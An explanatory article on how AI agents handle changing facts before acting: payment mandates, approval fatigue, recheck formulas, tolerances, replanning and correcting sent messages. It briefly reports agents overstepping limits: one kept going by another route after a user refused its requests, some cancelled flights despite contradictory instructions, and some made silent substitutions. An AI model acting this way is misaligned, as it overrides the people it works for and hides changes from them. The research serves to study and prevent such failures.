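AP2 has a separate budget limit for total spending, which requires the company checking the mandate to keep a running sum. A mandate for purchases "on demand" can omit the maximum number of orders. If it also had no budget or expiry time, nothing in it would cap total spending.

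A price limit also needs a clear unit. AP2 defines the amount range in the smallest unit of the currency, so a limit of 6,000 euros is written as 600000. But one of its examples has a maximum of 100.50, and it doesn't state a unit for the budget limit. If one company writes a limit in cents and another's software reads it as euros, a limit of 6,000 euros becomes 600,000 euros.

Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) describes the wider problem as a one-off instruction turning into an ongoing mandate. In the law firm's example, an agent pays every supplier invoice that matches an approved purchase order. Nobody checks individual payments, so the result depends on how the agent interprets the instruction. The UK government asked about consent and authentication in a July 2026 consultation on its payment rules.

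Limits also protect the user only if the company enforcing them can see them. A bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). EMVCo, the technical body behind the chip-card standards, has published a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. The framework would let card companies and merchants find out what the consumer had authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

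### People who approve without reading

An approval tied to exact content can still let an error through, because a signature shows that someone approved the content but not that they noticed every line. Matt Smith checked out a cart containing 72 eggs he didn't want, and a fingerprint of that cart would have matched.

Stricter binding can make managers review requests less carefully. An approval for an exact price lapses after every small price change, and a manager who has to keep reapproving may soon stop reading the requests, like a user who gets too many alerts. A broad mandate avoids the repeated requests but gives up most of the protection.

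A reasonable compromise is to fix some details exactly and set limits for others. For the chairs, the manager could approve this supplier, this item, 40 chairs, delivery by 12 June and a price of at most 150 euros each, with the approval expiring at noon. If the price rose from 140 to 148 euros, the agent could place the order without asking again. If it rose to 155, the agent would stop, and ordinary software could compare the new order with the approved one and show only the difference: "Price per chair: 140 → 155 euros. Total: 6,200 euros, 200 over your limit." The manager could then see why the agent had stopped without rereading the whole order.

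## Which facts should be frozen, which read again, and when should the agent stop?

An agent should freeze facts that someone has committed to, such as a quote or a spending limit, and reread facts that others can change. Rereading is worthwhile when the chance of a change, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of the check. The agent should stop and ask when the new value falls outside what the person allowed. An agent that never stops may buy something else without telling the person, but if it asks too often, people start approving its requests without reading them.

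### When is a check worth its cost?

For a fact that changes at random times, the formula used earlier for database transactions also gives the chance of a change before the agent acts. With a steady average rate r and a delay t, it is

P = 1 − e^(−rt)

Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, use this formula to study how search engines keep their copies of web pages current. If acting on an old value would cost L and a check costs c, the agent should check when

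P × L > c

Here are two cases with a delay of 30 minutes and a check that costs 0.05 euros:

| | Air fare | Supplier's account number |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between changes | 6 hours | 5 years |
| Loss from using an old value | 100 euros | 10,000 euros |
| Chance of a change in 30 minutes | 8.0% | about 0.001% |
| Expected loss without a check | about 8 euros | 0.11 euros |
| Delay after which a check pays | 11 seconds | 13 minutes |

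Both justify a check, the fare by a wide margin and the account number by a factor of two.

L should include only the loss that a check could prevent. If the agent has to buy the ticket at any price, knowing the new fare saves nothing. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on the principle that a check has value only if it can change what the agent does. In its example, an agent with a 60-day-old delivery address can send routine documents there without checking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable.

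They also allow for checks that give wrong answers and for agents that decline to act. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the address is out of date, declining to ship costs 20 euros, and a check costs 0.05 euros and is right 95% of the time. Their formulas then give three ranges:

- If a wrong delivery would cost less than 30 euros, ship without checking.
- Between 30 and about 3,430 euros, check first.
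- Above that, don't ship on the strength of this check.

The upper limit exists because an address that passes the check still has a 0.6% chance of being wrong. For a parcel worth 10,000 euros, that is an expected loss of 58 euros, more than the cost of declining. A more reliable check, such as a call to the customer, would raise the limit.

Wang and colleagues built this reasoning into AMV-Guard, a program that decides before each action whether to check, proceed or decline. When they varied only the size of the possible loss, it checked 0% of low-loss cases, 16% of medium ones and 63% of high ones. It allowed no harmful actions in the high-loss cases, while a version that ignored the size of the loss allowed them in 64%. In a second environment, where they used only the core of the method, 8% of cases ended in a harmful action, and the agent completed 28% of its tasks, compared with 36%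 without a guard.

How often an agent should reread facts also depends on how quickly its surroundings change. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011) cites 1991 experiments by Kinny and Georgeff in which agents that never reconsidered their plans did better in stable surroundings, while agents that reconsidered before every step did better in fast-changing ones.

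### Clustered changes, unknown rates and fraud

The formula assumes that changes come at random. Cho and Garcia-Molina tested this on about 720,000 pages from 270 popular websites, which they visited daily from February to June 1999. For pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the predicted pattern. But daily visits can't reveal several changes in one day, and four months is too short to study rare changes, so the test doesn't cover a fare that changes every six hours or an account number that changes every five years.

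Many changes cluster in time. *Timely crawling of high-quality ephemeral new content* (2013) mentions daily and weekly patterns in how often pages change. If a supplier updates its prices every Monday at 09:30, the formula gives a 0.3% chance of a change in any half hour. But an agent that reads the price at 09:15 on Monday and orders at 09:45 will almost certainly use an old price, and at other times the risk is close to zero. A developer who knows the schedule should use it instead of the average. Different facts can also change together, so an agent that finds a new price should reread the delivery date as well.

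Often nobody knows how often a fact changes. If an office checks a price 30 days in a row and finds no change, the daily chance of a change could still be almost 10%. For facts that change quickly, a daily check shows only whether the value differs from yesterday's, not how many times it changed in between. *Learning to Crawl* (2019) warns that poor estimates of the change rate for fast-changing web pages can keep a refresh schedule from ever becoming optimal.

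A rough estimate of how often a fact changes is often good enough. Checking the air fare would be worthwhile even if the fare changed only every six weeks, so the estimate of six hours could be wrong by a factor of more than 100. The estimate for the account number has much less room for error. If the number changed every 12 years instead of every five, the agent would skip the check under the rule.

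That would be a mistake because the formula leaves out fraud. A fraudster chooses when to send a false notice of a new account, perhaps just before a large invoice falls due. Rereading the notice returns the same false number. For a large payment, someone should confirm any new account number through a contact the office already had, whatever the formula's result.

### Lessons from web crawlers

Search engines face a similar problem on a much larger scale, since they can't revisit every page all the time. Cho and Garcia-Molina found that a search engine with few visits to spare should neglect the pages that change fastest. Suppose one page changes nine times a day and another once, and the search engine can refresh only one copy a day. A refresh at midday has a one in two chance of coming after the slow page's daily change, and then keeps the copy current for the other half of the day. The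 expected gain is

½ × ½ = ¼ of a day

For the fast page, each interval between changes is a ninth of a day, so the same calculation gives 1/36. In *Tractable near-optimal policies for crawling* (2018), Azar, Horvitz and colleagues also considered each page's importance. Their optimal schedule never visits a page whose importance divided by its change rate is below a threshold.

This advice suits an agent's long-term memory but not its last check before an action. A search engine copies pages before anyone asks for them, so its copy of a fast-changing page is usually out of date when someone does. An agent that reads a share price one second before it trades only needs the price to stay the same for that second. It should read the price when it acts and needn't store it for later tasks.

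Change notices would save unnecessary visits if they were reliable. In *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that up to 53% of search engines' visits find an unchanged page. They examined the notices that websites publish in sitemaps, which are lists of a site's pages. In one large collection, fewer than 20% of the notices matched a real change, and fewer than half of the changes came with a notice. An agent therefore can't treat the absence of a notice as proof that nothing has changed. If notices covered half of all fare changes, the chance of an unannounced change in 30 minutes would still be 4.1%, with an expected loss of about 4 euros.

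Age is also a poor measure of a copy's quality. *When to pull data from sensors for minimum Age of incorrect Information* (Kriouile and Assaad, 2022) uses a measure that also counts how far the copy differs from the source. A price that rises to 155 euros at 09:10 and returns to 140 by 09:30 does no harm to an order at 09:40, although the formula above counts two changes. If the copy stays on display, such as a price on the office's own website, the loss grows with every hour it is wrong.

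### What to hold fixed, by type of fact

| Fact | Hold fixed | Read again before acting | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget limit | the amount and what it covers | the money already spent, and whether the limit still applies | the manager |
| Quoted price | the price, quantity and deadline in the quote | whether the quote is still valid | the supplier, if the quote's terms allow it |
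| Recipient | the person's or company's permanent ID | the current address and role | the recipient, through a confirmed channel |
| Policy | which policy applies, and which date decides the version | the text in force on that date | the policy's owner |
| Published claim | the exact wording, source and date | whether the publisher has corrected or withdrawn it | the publisher |
| Historical figure | the figure, the period and the edition | whether a revision exists, if the task needs the latest figure | the body that publishes it |

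The agent doesn't appear in the last column because a budget limit wouldn't restrict its spending if it could raise that limit to fit a higher price. The agent does need to read the balance again, because other orders may have used part of the money since 09:00.

A price without a quote belongs in the third column. If a recipient has changed jobs, the agent should ask who should get the message now.

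An agent should normally follow the policy in force when it acts. If a company lowers its hotel limit at noon, a booking made at 13:00 has to stay within the new limit, even if the agent read the old one at 11:00. But if a client signed a contract in March that fixes the returns policy as of that date, the agent needs the March text, even if the policy has since changed. The fact record should therefore include the reason for using a particular version.

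A quotation has to keep its original wording, but a report shouldn't repeat a claim that its publisher has withdrawn. Statistical offices revise even historical figures, so a report that compares two years should take both figures from the same edition. Otherwise, a revision may look like growth.

Agents don't always pick the right facts to check. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave models six notes from earlier work and let them open the sources of two. One note banned a discount, but a later record had lifted the ban. The models opened that note's source in about one case in five, and 77% of their decisions followed the old ban. When the software used one of the two checks on the ban, the number of decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150.

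Putting the date of the source's last change beside each note made little difference. Telling the models to prefer notes that limit an option they are considering worked much better. That one-sentence instruction raised the share of correct decisions by 89 percentage points in a related test. The office manager's limit of 6,000 euros is the same kind of note, because it looks settled and decides whether the order can go ahead.

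### How much change to accept

A tolerance is the range of new values the agent may accept without asking. It should be measured from the value the person approved, not from the last reading. If the agent accepts any rise of up to 2% since its last check, five 2% rises can raise the price of a chair from 140 to 154.57 euros without breaking the rule.

Separate tolerances for price and quantity also need a cap on the total cost. A price of 148 euros and one spare chair may each be acceptable, but 41 chairs at 148 euros cost 6,068 euros, which may be too much. A lower bound on price is useful too, since a price of 14 euros probably means a typing error or a different product. Account numbers and product codes should match exactly.

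For the chairs, the responses might look like this:

| What has changed | Response |
|---|---|
| The price is 148 euros | order, and mention the new price in the final report |
| The supplier has sold out, but another has the same chair within the limits | replan if the manager left the choice of supplier open, otherwise ask |
| The price is 155 euros | ask |
| The client has cancelled the project | abandon the order and release the money |
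| Delivery has moved, and the client already has the old date | correct the email |

At 155 euros each, the agent could buy 38 chairs for 5,890 euros and stay under the limit. But the manager asked for 40, and the agent doesn't know whether two people can do without a chair. It should let the manager choose between buying 38, paying 6,200 euros for all 40, or waiting. If the manager doesn't answer in time, the agent shouldn't place the order.

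### Repair the plan or make a new one?

When a change breaks part of a plan, the agent can repair that part or replan everything. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on 500 travel plans in which a flight, hotel or attraction had become unavailable. In 125 of them no solution existed, and the agent had to report this without relaxing the traveller's requirements. The best replanning method handled 97.0% of the cases correctly and a repair method 96.8%. But replanning changed an average of 6.6 items and kept 65% of the original plan, while repair changed one item and kept 93%. When several things failed at once, replanning had the highest success rate.

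Those extra changes matter if other people rely on the plan. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, puts a price σ on each changed step. If a repaired plan is worth Δ less than a new one, and planning costs are negligible, repair is better when

σ × (steps changed by replanning − steps changed by repair) > Δ

Based on Yuan and colleagues' averages, the agent should keep the repaired itinerary over a new one that is 50 euros better if each changed booking costs the people involved more than about 9 euros. Tewari's full model also includes giving up, which is best when an alternative, such as handing the task to a person, is worth more than either plan. The argument is mathematical, and nobody has tested it on agents at work.

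Replanning won't help if the agent misunderstands the problem, as agents often did in STT-Arena. The agent should reread the facts that changed before it makes a new plan.

### Stopping too often, or not at all

Agents are poor judges of when to stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has one version in which the agent should act and another in which a single detail makes acting wrong. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of the pairs. On pairs where two sources contradicted each other, such as a file dated 2024 and a register that lists 2025, the models averaged only 28%.

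In 74% of the failures where the problem emerged during the work, the agent had already seen it in a tool result and carried on. Several agents cancelled a flight before they noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. There are newer models now, but the results are a good reason to have software compare the values and hold the action if they don't match, and to leave irreversible steps until last.

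An agent that stops for every doubt will often stop when nothing is wrong, as with the false alarms on busy web pages. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a program that checks an agent's commands before they run. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands but also stopped 10% of valid ones. If one command in 100 is invalid, the program raises about ten false alarms for every real error. Some of its checks caught half of the errors without raising any false alarms. A check like that can block an action by itself, but actions flagged by less certain checks need review, first by the agent and then by a person.

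Too many prompts also wear people down. In a survey of 16 users for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 chose "Always Allow" to get rid of prompts, and only three read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 290 reports about agents that work with files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. One user interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described refusing several requests, after which the agent carried on with a different approach. The software should therefore block the result the person refused, such as any order above 6,000 euros, and not only one command.

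If the agent makes a substitution without telling the person, they may never find out, which is worse than being asked an unnecessary question. When a change is within the tolerance, the agent can avoid both by noting it in the final report.

### Conclusions that lose their support

When a price changes, the agent also has to recheck the total and the decision to order. A change affects more steps when more of them depend on each other. In Tewari's model, if a random step fails in a chain of n steps, the agent has to review an average of (n + 1)/2 steps, including the failed one. For nine steps, the average is five if they form a chain and one if they are all independent.

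*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulated long conversations in which an agent publishes software and other items that have passed a check. In one, a software library passes because it uses a component signed with a valid key. Many conversations later, a notice arrives that the key is no longer valid, with no mention of the library. Agents with ordinary notes published 62% of the items that had failed for such indirect reasons. Tether, a memory system that stores what each result depended on, reduced this to 0.3% with 37% fewer checks than when everything was checked. Discarding all earlier results after any failure was just as safe but took 32% more checks than Tether. When the conversations mentioned the dependencies separately from the results, Tether missed more of them, and the agents published 9% to 22% of the failed items.

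A changed fact doesn't always overturn the conclusions drawn from it. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes StateGraph, software that checks whether a conclusion would still hold if the earlier fact no longer did. Suppose an office has booked an assembler for 12 June, and then delivery of its chairs moves to 26 June. If the chairs were the only reason for the booking, the software marks it for replanning. If the assembler also has desks to put together on 12 June, the booking stands. If the connection between the fact and the conclusion is weak, the software marks the conclusion as uncertain.

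In a test of 50 cases, StateGraph beat CUPMem, the memory system described earlier, by 7 points on conclusions one step away and by 26 points on those at least three steps away. StateGraph's designers wrote the cases, so the result needs a larger independent test.

Truth-maintenance systems, which Doyle described in 1979, already stored the reasons for each belief and revised the belief when those reasons no longer held. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends that agents also record unfinished checks. If the supplier's website is down when the agent tries to reread the price, the agent should keep the total marked as unconfirmed until a later attempt succeeds.

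### Correcting a message already sent

The client relies on the delivery date long after the email has gone out. Suppose the agent sends it on 2 June, and such dates change every two months on average. The chance that the date changes before 12 June is

1 − e^(−10/60) ≈ 15%

About one email in seven would then need a correction, even if the agent checked the date carefully before sending. The fact record for the date should list every message that included it, with the actual recipients, so that the software can find those emails when the date changes. It can then treat each one like any other conclusion whose supporting fact has changed.

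A correction is worth sending if the reader could still act on the old value. It should include both values and refer to the earlier message, as in "Delivery has moved from 12 June to 26 June. Please disregard the date in my email of 2 June." The agent should send it to everyone who received the earlier message and to any new contact the client has since named.

An email can go out even if the mail tool returns an error. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends checking whether the first attempt took effect before repeating it. If the sent folder contains the email with 12 June, the client needs a correction. If the email never went out, the agent can send it with the right date.

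Like a compensating step in a saga, a correction can't undo everything, so sending it quickly can matter more than making it complete. If the supplier has withdrawn the 12 June date but not yet confirmed a new one, the agent should tell the client at once that the old date no longer holds and send the new one later.
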